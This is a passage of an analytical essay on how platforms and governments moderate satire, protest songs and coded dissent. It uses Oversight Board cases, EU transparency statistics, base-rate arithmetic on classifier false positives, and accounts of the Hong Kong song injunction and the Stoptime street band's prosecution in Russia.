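YouTube handled a better-known protest song, "Glory to Hong Kong", without interpreting it. An anonymous composer released the song during the city's pro-democracy protests in 2019, and crowds sang it in shopping centres. It isn't heavily coded, since its lyrics include the protesters' slogan about liberating Hong Kong. The city's government became especially angry in 2022, when the organisers of a rugby tournament in South Korea played it instead of the Chinese national anthem. Officials asked Google, which owns YouTube, to put the Chinese anthem at the top of its search results, and Google declined.

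In June 2023 the government asked a court for an injunction against the song and listed 32 YouTube videos of it. A judge refused, partly because of the possible effect on innocent people's speech, but the Court of Appeal granted the injunction in May 2024. It noted that internet companies had indicated they would act if a court ordered it. Within a week, YouTube had blocked the 32 videos in Hong Kong and left them available elsewhere. YouTube said it was disappointed by the ruling.

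The judges had decided what the song meant and the government had supplied the videos' addresses, so YouTube only needed to geoblock the 32 videos on the list. How well a model understood Cantonese allusions would have made no difference to those videos. A list doesn't cover new recordings, but fear of the law can lead companies to remove material that isn't listed. The song's makers said later that month that their distributor, a British company, had withdrawn it from music services because of the injunction.

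YouTube blocked the Hong Kong song in only one territory, after two court hearings and a public judgment. Meta removed "Secrets Not Safe" from Instagram worldwide without either, because the platform's own rules apply everywhere. A police force that persuades a platform to enforce its own rules can therefore get a song removed more widely, and with less publicity, than a government with a court order.

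### One image out of eight

In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem across eight images, days after President Javier Milei attacked "radical feminism" and the "LGBT agenda" in a speech. The poem criticises people who think the government's policies won't affect them, and calls on them to protest. The second image says that perhaps the reader isn't a "*puto, trava*, woman, retiree or a student". The first two words are slurs for gay men and trans women, but many Argentine activists also use these words about themselves.

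The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes how Meta removed one image from a poem posted as eight images. No user had reported the poem. Meta's software flagged the second image but missed the fourth, which contained one of the same slurs. The moderator who received the flagged image couldn't see the other seven, and removed it for hateful conduct. A second reviewer rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the image when the Board took the case, and the Board ruled that the poem had broken no rule.

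Human reviewers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but these reviewers saw less of the poem than any reader on Instagram. Seeing all eight images might not have been enough either, because Meta lets its ordinary moderators consider a writer's intent only when the post makes it clear. Meta's example of a clear case was a sentence stating that the writer denounces the use of the slur, which few poets would include.

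Earlier that month, Meta had announced that its software would concentrate on serious offences such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious ones, Meta would mostly wait until a user reported a post, and would require more confidence before removing anything. Yet some weeks after the announcement, its software flagged a poem that no user had reported. Perhaps the change took time to reach Argentina, or perhaps slurs still counted as serious offences.

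A policy of waiting for complaints would have protected the poem, but not the Khamenei cartoon or the "two buttons" meme, which users had reported. It wouldn't have protected the Colombian cartoon either, because that was in a bank of content linked to criminal organisations, which Meta still wants software to find. Such a policy also gives more influence to people who are willing to complain, and a government's supporters may be very willing to do so.

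Meta also uses language models to give a second opinion on some posts before it acts, and to take posts that probably break no rule out of the queue for human review. Both uses should reduce wrongful removals if the models recognise satire. If they don't, they could do little harm to a satirist, since the post would go to a person as before. The Board wants such tools to consider whole posts instead of isolated parts. In a February 2026 ruling on monkey emoji aimed at Black people, it also recommended that Meta audit its training data and update it regularly, according to CyberWell (2026), a group that campaigns against online antisemitism.

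TikTok is more open about relying on automation. It checks every upload automatically and sends some to moderators. In 2025, while cutting moderation jobs in London and Berlin, it said that automation had both found and removed more than 85% of the videos it took down for breaking its rules. YouTube's published figures also attribute most of its video removals to automated detection, but they record only how a video was first detected. A person may then have decided to remove it, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared.

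None of these figures separates satire or music from spam and pornography, which are far more common and easier to recognise. Platforms expanded automation quickly in 2020, when the pandemic kept many moderators away from work. The EFF, an American digital rights group, warned then that the change might become permanent, and in 2026 it described automated moderation as "the new norm".

### Do the remedies work?

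The simplest remedy is to write an exception for satire into the rules. Facebook already had one in its hate speech policy when it removed the "two buttons" meme, but it hadn't told users. It had dropped a broader exception for humour after a civil rights audit in 2020 because it couldn't define "funny" in a way that moderators could apply. Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its 'Satire Exception' for Moderating Content* reported that Facebook agreed to publish the satire exception after the Board's ruling.

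Publishing the satire exception in its hate speech rules told users what to argue in an appeal, but Meta went on removing satire. In the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024), Meta had used its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations to remove an invented exchange on X that made fun of Musk. In another Board case, it removed a cartoonist's drawing about the Taliban's treatment of Afghan women under the same policy. The Star's *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024) reports that Meta blamed human error for removing a picture that mocked Kamala Harris and her running mate, Tim Walz. An exception in the hate speech rules doesn't help when a moderator thinks a post praises terrorists or is sexual. Meta also told the Board in the drill music case that its rules on violence had no explicit exception for humour, satire or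 art, and that it preferred to remove artists' work when in doubt.

YouTube has a general exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had also told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest even if as much as half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter. The higher limit should help a long documentary more than a three-minute song.

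It is less clear how platforms will treat satirists who use AI to make politicians appear to say things they never said. The Oversight Board agreed to consider a video, apparently made with AI, of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar losing patience with automated campaign calls. The user then deleted the post, and *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* records that the case ended in May 2026 without a ruling.

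Another remedy is to employ reviewers who know the language and the local context, and to give them time. The Board asked for this in 2021. It would have helped with the Urdu mistranslation and the drill slang, but it would have been of little use in the Iranian case, where the moderator had to follow a fixed rule, or in the Argentine case, where the moderator had only one of the eight images. No published test seems to compare reviewers' accuracy on satire before and after such a change.

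The best evidence for any remedy concerns the Khamenei slogan. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* accepts that the slogan was part of political speech during the protests and unlikely to cause physical harm by itself, and the company told its moderators to allow it in that context. The Board then counted public posts containing the slogan before and after its ruling. Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) reports a statistically significant increase of about 30% on Instagram, but no significant change in Facebook groups and pages. The Instagram result is encouraging, but the course of the protests may also have changed how often people posted the slogan, and a count can't separate that from the effect of the new rule.

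This remedy was also unusually easy to apply because it concerned one fixed phrase in one country, whereas a platform can't make an exception for each newly invented metaphor. Meta had made temporary exceptions for the same phrase three times between 2019 and 2021, but became reluctant to make more after critics objected to its allowing some "death to" statements following Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

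For matching banks, the Board recommended an automatic review of any image whose removal is often overturned on appeal, a time limit for removing wrong entries, and published error rates. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta says it was building ways to flag suspect entries and testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns of false positives. This is the right kind of repair because it corrects the entry instead of one copy at a time. But Meta already had a warning in the Colombian case and nobody acted on it, so the new tools will work only if someone is responsible for acting on what they flag.

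Appeals could also include more information from users. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes its commitment to let people state that their post falls under an exception to the hate speech rules. The Board later reported that Meta received more than seven million appeals about hate speech in February 2024, and that eight in ten users added such an explanation. About a third of those users said that their post was a joke. People clearly want to explain themselves, but someone who posted sincere hate speech could also claim to be joking, and the figures don't show how often an explanation changed the result.

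The drill case also showed that users normally could not appeal decisions made by Meta's specialists. Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* (2025) addresses the recommendation to let people appeal these decisions to the Board. This right would matter most to people whose work a government has complained about, but they also need to know about the complaint. Meta notified the Instagram user both times it removed the song but never mentioned the police.

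The EU's Digital Services Act goes further than Meta's voluntary measures. A platform must give users specific reasons for a removal, including whether it used software to find the post or make the decision. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. If that fails, they can go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Meta's software closed the Khamenei cartoonist's appeal unread, which would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The rules would cover the Italian who joked about Mussolini's head, but not the writers in Peru, Iran or Argentina.

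Platforms also have to send their reasons for removals to a public EU database, but it has no category for satire or art, so it can't show whether the law has kept any from being removed. The Board has asked Meta to assess each year how accurately it judges veiled threats, and to include false positive rates for political speech. That would be more useful than the database, but Meta replied that accuracy is hard to assess because so much depends on regional and historical context. As of January 2026, Meta was still working on the recommendation.

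## How much legitimate speech does detection remove by mistake?

About one in ten posts that Meta removed in the third quarter of 2025 should have stayed up, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. No platform seems to publish a figure for satire, protest songs or political art. If a system searched for coded dissent, a far larger share of its removals would probably be mistakes, because coded dissent is so rare.

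### When dissent is rare

Suppose software checks one million posts, of which 1,000 are coded dissent. It correctly flags 84% of the coded posts, or 840, and wrongly flags 16% of the other 999,000, or 159,840. About one flag in 190 is correct, a precision of 0.5%.

These numbers are illustrative, but 84% is close to GPT-5.4's accuracy in the test by Firoozfar and colleagues. Nearly half of the posts in that test were coded, compared with one in 1,000 in this example.

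| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 840 | 159,840 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 840 | 9,990 | 7.8% |
| 0.1% | 840 | 999 | 46% |
| 0.01% | 840 | 100 | 89% |

The lower rows assume a better model that still finds 840 coded posts, not the same model with a higher threshold.

Research on hate speech, which is also rare, shows the same problem with real posts. *HateDay* (2024) tested publicly available detectors on a representative day of tweets. To catch more than 80% of the hateful ones, human moderators would have had to review at least 10% of everything posted that day. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that GPT-5.1, too, achieved high recall only with very low precision. The false alarms were mainly crude or aggressive tweets that didn't target a protected group, which could easily include someone swearing at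 a minister. On average, such tweets made up 38% of those that models ranked in the most hateful 0.5%.

A low base rate also makes accuracy a nearly useless measure. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight platforms gave the EU for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%, so its systems missed almost half of what they should have found. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%, which is so low that it may have calculated recall differently from the others.

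### Why companies remove posts that are probably harmless

A company also has to decide how sure it needs to be before it removes a post. Suppose that leaving up a forbidden post costs the company *M*, and removing a harmless one costs it *W*. If *p* is the probability that a post is forbidden, leaving it up costs *p* × *M* on average, and removing it costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Removal is cheaper when

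*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*).

If leaving up a forbidden post costs a company as much as removing a permitted one, the company should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be forbidden. If leaving up a forbidden post costs 50 times as much, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. About 98% of the posts just above that threshold are permitted, but the company saves money by removing them all. Even if the model correctly estimates that a satirical song has a 3% chance of breaking the law, the company would still remove it.

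Russia's drug propaganda law, with its maximum fine of 1.5 million roubles, can put a bookseller in this position. If the shop expects to earn 30,000 roubles from a book and is sure that the authorities would notice a violation, the ratio is 50 to 1. If they would notice only one violation in ten, the expected fine drops to 150,000 roubles and the threshold rises to about 17%. LitRes, which admitted that many of the books it withdrew didn't directly break the law, behaved like a company with a low threshold. *W* covers only the company's own loss, so it leaves out what the author and readers lose unless they take their business elsewhere.

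Lawsuits, like fines, can lead platforms to remove legitimate speech. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that copyright filters in the United States and the EU went from missing too much to removing too much, as platforms tried to avoid being sued by copyright holders. The filters are supposed to allow legal uses of other people's work but often fail to. Musical parody is an obvious example, since it needs a tune that people already know. Short deadlines may add to the errors, and *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) warns that very fast removal can lower precision.

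Fines don't always lead to more removals, though. Germany's NetzDG law threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million, yet *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that Twitter's removals were no higher in German than in other languages. The law mainly punished systematic failures, so any one post added very little to the expected fine, and the formula gives a high threshold for removal. Over-removal is a bigger danger under laws like Russia's, where a single book or song can bring a penalty.

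### Ten threats in a million people

Governments have to set thresholds too. If the threshold is low, the system catches loyal citizens, who come to resent it, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents. The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in April 2026.

In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police can ignore the alerts and pay for a system they don't use, or investigate them and alienate the public. Having an analyst check every alert reduces the harm but creates a backlog that slows the system down.

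Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that better AI can't escape the dilemma because "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". The arithmetic stays the same, but its result depends heavily on the false positive rate. At 0.01%, the same scan would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000, and a police force could investigate them all in a few weeks. At 0.001%, there would be about ten, so roughly half of the flags would be correct. The government would still face a trade-off, but a very small one.

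Detection of coded speech is still far from a false positive rate of 0.01%. With the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 10% of the uncoded English posts in the test by Firoozfar and colleagues. In the Bluesky sample, Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless posts. Two checks in a row, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would reach 0.01% if their mistakes were unrelated, but different models tend to make the same mistakes. It would also be hard to tell whether a system had reached 0.01%, because people disagree about what counts as satire far more often than once in 10,000 posts, and disagreements among reviewers would hide the model's errors.

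Their other two arguments are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the software flags, so an error rate measured last year may be wrong today. Local officials also distort the data, because they have reason to suppress alerts when the leadership demands stability and to inflate them when it demands vigilance. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. A count of false positives would include those depositors, even though better software wouldn't have helped them.

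### Does a censor mind?

The dilemma is harder for police than for censors. A wrongful arrest angers a family and may draw a crowd to the police station. A Weibo user whose river crab recipe is deleted will be annoyed and post something else. *W* in the formula is therefore small for a censor, who can set a low threshold and accept many mistakes.

Some of those mistakes may even help governments censor speech, because people who can't tell what is forbidden tend to avoid anything close to it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a "panopticon bluff", in which governments exaggerate what their software can detect so that citizens censor themselves. According to the paper, the bluff will fail once people see the system make obvious errors, as many Chinese people did with the health codes. Wrongly removed posts may be less likely to expose the bluff, because losing a post is rarely as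 serious as being kept at home by a health code, and the author may never learn that software was responsible.

China requires chatbots to refuse fewer than 5% of test questions on permitted subjects, which suggests that the government cares somewhat about errors. But 5% is a generous allowance. A platform that wrongly flagged 5% of the 999,000 ordinary posts in the first example would flag 49,950 of them.

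### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Meta checks its own removals to estimate precision, the share that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The prevalence of forbidden content stayed about the same in most categories, so Meta doesn't seem to have reduced its mistakes simply by removing less. This is modest evidence that a platform can make fewer mistaken removals without missing more forbidden content.

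Meta also estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

Satire could have a much higher error rate without affecting these averages. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), 46% of the 23.8 million posts and other items that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025 were spam, which is fairly easy to recognise.

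Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of rule-breaking content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, and that the company says 97.6% of their decisions proved correct. Trujillo and colleagues count about 259 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative in that period. If both percentages apply to all of these actions, the software made nearly 6 million mistakes.

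Appeals give another measure. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed. Independent reviewers side with users more often. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's independent dispute bodies, examined nearly 600 removals by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms between April 2025 and March 2026 and overturned 52% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It also overturned 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up, so it isn't simply lenient towards speakers.

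The table compares its results with Meta's own appeals in the EU in the first half of 2025, using the Facebook report and Meta's Instagram report (Meta, 2025).

| Reason for removal | Facebook complaints that led to restoration | Instagram complaints that led to restoration | Removals overturned by Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 41% | 52% | 61% of 36 |
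| Violence | 16% | 19% | 60% of 20 |
| Hate speech | 12% | 16% | 45% of 77 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 55% | 59% | 48% of 229 |

The first three rows matter most for political satire because they cover the rules Meta used to remove the Colombian cartoon and the "two buttons" meme. For violence and hate speech, the independent reviewers overturned removals about three times as often as Meta did. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers saw very few cases, from several platforms, and only from users who kept pursuing their appeals. Another EU dispute body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The gap between 52% and 84.4% suggests that the result depends heavily on which cases reach each body.

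Human reviewers make many of these mistakes. Software carried out 11% of Facebook's removals for violence and incitement in the EU and 61% of Instagram's, yet complaints succeeded at a similar rate on both platforms. The EU's public database doesn't reliably show whether a person or software handled an individual post. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram listed none of their decisions as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X listed nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it had made them almost instantly.

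### Languages

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals that it later reversed. The table shows this rate for some of the 24 official EU languages in the first half of 2025.

| Language | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| German | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% |
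| English | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 12.2% |

On Instagram, the most widely spoken languages have low rates, as one would expect if the software had more text to learn from in those languages. The pattern on Facebook is nearly the opposite, although the same company runs both. A low rate in Slovenian may mean that the software makes few mistakes, that few Slovenians appeal, or that reviewers wrongly reject their appeals.

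Few other figures exist to compare these with. None of the other platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied covered all 24 languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave their figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The public database doesn't help because, as *Trading nuance for scale* points out, the law doesn't require platforms to record the language of a post they moderate.

### Why appeals miss most mistakes

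Most people never complain when a platform removes their posts. Facebook received about 2.25 million complaints about removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, roughly one for every eleven removals. It restored 786,034 items, equal to 35% of the complaints but only 3.3% of the removals. If one removal in ten was wrong there, the rate Meta estimates worldwide, about two-thirds of the wrongly removed items stayed down.

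Meta cautions that some posts it restored did break its rules and that it never restores some posts it removed by mistake. Its overturn rates also leave out posts it restored more than a month after the reporting period ended. The appeals process may also discourage people from appealing. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

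Mistakes are even harder to count when a platform demotes a post, so that fewer people see it, instead of removing it. Facebook demoted about 497,000 items in the EU for nudity or sexual content and received 86,405 complaints. Instagram demoted 1.85 million and received 489 complaints. More than half of the complaints succeeded on each service, so Instagram's users can't have had much less reason to complain. They probably didn't know their posts had been demoted.

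Independent review also has gaps. In about two-thirds of the removal cases Appeals Centre Europe decided, the platform never sent the content, so the user won by default without anyone examining the post. The platforms also don't consistently report whether they carried out the decisions.

### Who bears the errors?

Mistakes affect some languages and groups more than others. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that models performed particularly badly in non-European languages, but also worse in English than in several other European languages. Groups that reuse insults aimed at them also risk having legitimate speech removed, as the Argentine poem showed. So do people who document war crimes, because their videos can look like the propaganda that platforms want to remove. EFF cites a 2020 warning by Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence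 of serious crimes has disappeared this way.

Filters can also be stricter about some words than others. In her tests of GPT-4, Boicel got a warning for the quotation from Malcolm X but none for a 1940s valentine that made a joke of an insult to Chinese people. An activist quoting a speech against racism would have been more likely to get a warning than someone sharing the valentine. Current models may behave differently.

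Automated rules are a problem for artists who work with nudity. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with both nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. It isn't publicly known whether software or a person originally removed the photo.

Losing an account is much worse for a musician than losing one picture, since the account may be how they reach most of their listeners. Instagram closed 43.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, mostly on suspicion of being fake or otherwise breaking its rules for accounts. It later restored 4.6 million after complaints, about one for every ten it closed. Independent review offers little help with suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 complaints about them,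 but platforms supplied the content it needed in fewer than 150.

### Songs that nobody releases

An artist can make the same calculation as a platform. Suppose a singer gains *V* if a daring line stays up and loses *L* if the platform removes it and closes the singer's account. The singer should cut the line if the chance of losing the account this way exceeds *V* / (*V* + *L*). If *L* is 50 times *V*, that threshold is again about 2%. So even rare mistakes can lead artists to cut legitimate lines, especially when nobody publishes the error rate for satire and artists have to guess it from what has happened to others.

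No published study seems to measure how wrongful automated removals affect what artists write, so how often they censor themselves in response is unknown. The clearest evidence of self-censorship comes from Russia, where rappers rewrote lyrics and withdrew old songs before the drug law took effect. They feared fines and prison, though, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how artists respond to a faulty classifier.

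The Iranian slogan is a better clue to what happens when a platform relaxes a rule. Some of the 30% rise in Instagram posts containing *marg bar* may have come from people who had avoided posting the phrase, and some from posts that Meta would previously have deleted. To separate the two, researchers would need to count every uploaded post, including those Meta removed, and only Meta has that record.

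## Do the machines' blind spots protect dissidents?

When software misses a coded song, the song stays available and its singer may escape police attention. Writers relied on censors missing things long before computers, and some thought it worked very well. It still works for some people, but the protection is often brief, and it helps audiences more than it helps singers who use their own names.

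### Three lively sentences in a dull book

The best-known argument for the power of coded writing is the political philosopher Leo Strauss's 1941 essay *Persecution and the Art of Writing*. Strauss argues that persecution can't stop people from thinking independently, or even from printing forbidden ideas, if they know how to write "between the lines".

He imagines a historian in a totalitarian country who has come to doubt the official history of religion. No official would stop the historian from publishing an attack on the liberal view. The historian has to describe that view to attack it, and he does so in a dull style, with technical terms and too many quotations. Then he writes three or four lively sentences that put the liberal case better than liberals ever did. A bright young reader notices them, and afterwards finds the official slogans in the rest of the book disgusting and then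 boring.

Strauss thinks such a book can reach strangers, which private conversation can't, without getting its author executed. One reason is that thoughtless people read carelessly and miss the passage. The other is that the censor has to prove the author's intention, and a clumsy sentence might be either a signal or a mistake, since "even Homer nods".

Both reasons are weaker now. Software can process dull pages as thoroughly as lively ones, so a passage buried in tedium is less well hidden. Strauss also limits the argument about proof to persecution that stays "within the bounds of legal procedure". His only answer to the problem of a clever reader who finds the hidden meaning and reports it is that this literature couldn't exist if there were no connection at all between being thoughtful and being trustworthy. Careful writers aren't necessarily decent either, and people who spread hatred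 also use codes.

### Green branches in a bundle of dead wood

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the American political scientist James C. Scott extends Strauss's argument from philosophers to slaves, serfs and peasants. He uses the term "hidden transcript" for what powerless people say when the powerful can't hear them. Some of it reaches the public in disguise.

His examples include practical tricks used by villagers in eighteenth-century England, who were allowed to take dead wood from the forest but not living trees. Some secretly cut a tree's bark just below ground level, waited for the tree to die and then openly carried it away. Others hid green branches inside a bundle of dead wood and, if nobody checked, put more in the next one.

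A song with an innocent surface meaning can work like the bundle. Scott thinks that people are always testing what they can get away with, and that when someone goes slightly too far without punishment, others follow. On this view, a blind spot that lets one singer's song through also helps other singers, who learn that they can say at least as much.

Some critics see coded grumbling as a safety valve that releases anger that might otherwise lead to rebellion. Scott answers that psychological experiments mostly suggest the opposite, since people who have suffered an injustice stay angry unless they can hit back at whoever caused it. He adds that many revolts began during the carnivals that were supposed to prevent them. He also thinks talk and action support each other. For example, when an English blacksmith was accused of breaking a landowner's dam, the prosecution couldn't find a witness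 within five miles.

*Anger in Repressive Regimes* (2004) disputes Scott's view that suppressed anger will one day explode. It argues that protest in Central Europe after 1980 took indirect, satirical and carnival-like forms. If so, coded speech matters even more than Scott thought, because jokes were a large part of the protest in those countries.

### Telling people what they already know

Loseff is more sceptical that a coded work can tell readers much, because it relies on knowledge they already share with the author. The Soviet poet Markin wrote about a buoykeeper called Isaich, and informed readers recognised the banned novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn from his patronymic, Isayevich. They gathered that Markin admired Solzhenitsyn, but most people who knew the nickname probably already did too.

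Coded speech can carry information in private. In one of Loseff's examples, a man on the telephone offers a bored friend Gorky's story "Old Man Arkhip and Lyonka", using the title to refer to Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* because the two sound alike in Russian. But Loseff thinks readers of coded writing in print mainly enjoyed seeing a writer outwit the authorities, as a circus audience enjoys a tightrope walker.

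The singer Diana Loginova, who performs as Naoko, describes a more serious benefit. She led Stoptime, the street band that St Petersburg police arrested in October 2025 after it performed "Cooperative Swan Lake" and other songs by exiled musicians. According to Meduza's *A Russian lawmaker offered to make Stoptime’s teenage frontwoman a patriotic star* (2026), she wanted to ease the loneliness that had set in after 2021 and 2022. One listener wrote that seeing a square full of people singing Noize MC had shown "that there are others like me". Russians who oppose the war can't safely ask their neighbours what they think, so a crowd singing along gives them valuable evidence that others share their views.

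How listeners understood the songs depended on what they already knew. When drunken men in military uniform demanded a pro-Kremlin hit, the band played it, then announced "a truly patriotic song" and started Pornofilmy's "This Will Pass". The men turned round and left. Loginova's mother, Ira, came to almost every performance but did not know that the song's line about a wet bag over the head referred to police torture.

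### How long do coded posts last?

A code that only ten friends understand is fairly safe, but it does little as public protest. As more people learn the code, censors will learn it too. Loseff saw this happen in the Soviet Union. By the time he was writing, semi-official critics had begun to use "Aesopian language" as an accusation, for example against the literary anthology *Metropol*, and more and more opposition writers preferred to publish abroad or circulate typescripts.

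A code is most useful while readers understand it and censors don't. The best measurement of that period is more than a decade old. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert took posts that Weibo had censored, replaced the sensitive words with homophones and reposted them. The disguised posts stayed up three times as long as the originals. In a separate test, most of the Chinese-speaking participants could understand 99% of the posts.

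Their program varied the homophones, so adding one to a blocklist didn't stop the rest, and a search for them would also return many innocent posts. The researchers estimated that dealing with this would require another 15 hours of human work a day at Weibo for every censored keyword.

A post that lasts three times as long could still be gone in a few hours. *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), by Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, tracked about 3,500 Weibo users whose posts were often deleted, and found that nearly 90% of deletions happened within a day. But a few extra hours are useful if most people see a post soon after it goes up.

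These results date from when moderation relied on keyword lists and human checkers. The best language models have since beaten native speakers at interpreting new Chinese puns, at least when told that there is a hidden meaning to find, so the estimate of 15 hours probably no longer holds.

No recent study seems to compare how long coded and plain posts stay up, or how many people each kind reaches. Survival alone would be a misleading measure, because a plain post that stays up for an hour could reach more people than a coded post that stays up for years. The coded post might last because hardly anyone understands it, or because the platform has quietly stopped recommending it.

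Popularity doesn't always end a code's protection, as the survival of Dao Lang's "Luocha Haishi" in China showed.

### Denounced by a reader, an editor and a deputy

People can still punish a writer whose code has fooled the censors. In May 1941 a Soviet children's magazine printed "A May Song" by Daniil Kharms. In the poem, children get up early to shout "hooray for Stalin" louder than everyone else, and if an enemy attacks, Marshal Voroshilov will lead them into battle "on a horse". Loseff interprets the poem as satire, marked by its absurd repetitions. It got past the censors, but police arrested Kharms that August after an informer reported him for defeatist remarks. He died in a prison hospital the following year.

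Stoptime's case also began with people. Loginova, the guitarist Alexander Orlov and the drummer Vladislav Leontyev performed songs by Noize MC, Monetochka and other "foreign agents" on the streets from June 2025. In August a video of them by the local outlet Bumaga drew more than a million views, according to Re: Russia. Police detained the band for playing after 10 p.m. and let them go with a fine.

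In mid-October three people called on the authorities to investigate: Larisa Tyurina, a supporter of the Russian Community movement; Marina Akhmedova, the editor of the pro-Kremlin news agency Regnum; and Mikhail Romanov, a member of parliament. Akhmedova had posted a video of a crowd singing along and argued that people were deliberately coming out to protest. Police arrested Loginova on 15 October. There is no public evidence that software found the songs, and the police had little need for it because so many people were watching and filming.

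One of the songs, Monetochka's "You're a Soldier", is deniable in the way Strauss had in mind. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian singer who performed songs by anti-war artists* (2025), its narrator tells a soldier that whichever war he fights, she will be "on the other side". She doesn't name a war. Mediazona's *Repeat performance* (2025) reports that an independent linguistic analysis found no mention of Russia or its army in the lyrics. The judge still convicted Loginova of "discrediting" the army and fined her 30,000 roubles.

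Her time in jail came mostly from another charge, organising a gathering that disturbed public order. That charge concerned the size of the audience, so deniable lyrics were no defence. Evidence in her favour didn't help much either. When Loginova pointed out that she hadn't performed on the date in the first police report, officers crossed out the date and wrote in another in front of her. At a hearing in November, her lawyer used map data to argue that the 25 people in a later report couldn't have blocked the space around them. The judge gave Loginova and Orlov another 13 days each.

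Officials also offered her a way out. According to Meduza, FSB officers told her that if she wanted to be popular she would have to cooperate. Romanov's aides wanted the band to repent at a press conference and then sing in hospitals for veterans of the war. Loginova agreed but changed her mind a day later. She was released on 23 November, after 39 days, and went straight to the airport with her mother. Orlov left Russia a day after his own release, with an army summons waiting for him. The Moscow Times' *After arrests for anti-war songs, a young street band is rebuilding its life in exile* (2026) reports that Leontyev quit the band and stayed in Russia.

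The band released its first album in June 2026. That October the Justice Ministry added Loginova and Orlov to its register of "foreign agents", according to Meduza's *Stoptime, a St. Petersburg street band, found fame covering musicians Russia branded ‘foreign agents’* (2026). The radio station Govorit Moskva summarised the grounds for listing Loginova, none of which depends on the hidden meaning of a song: she had openly opposed the war, spread false information about the authorities' policies and worked with other "foreign agents".

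Scott argues that rulers punish one person in public to discourage others from testing the limits. At first the arrests had partly the opposite effect. Other street musicians performed banned songs in support, and one of them, Yevgeny Mikhailov in Yekaterinburg, got 14 days in jail, according to Meduza's *Nothing but the anti-Kremlin hits* (2025). The longer-term effect is harder to judge, because nobody can count the musicians who decided not to play such songs.

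### A death sentence for a rapper

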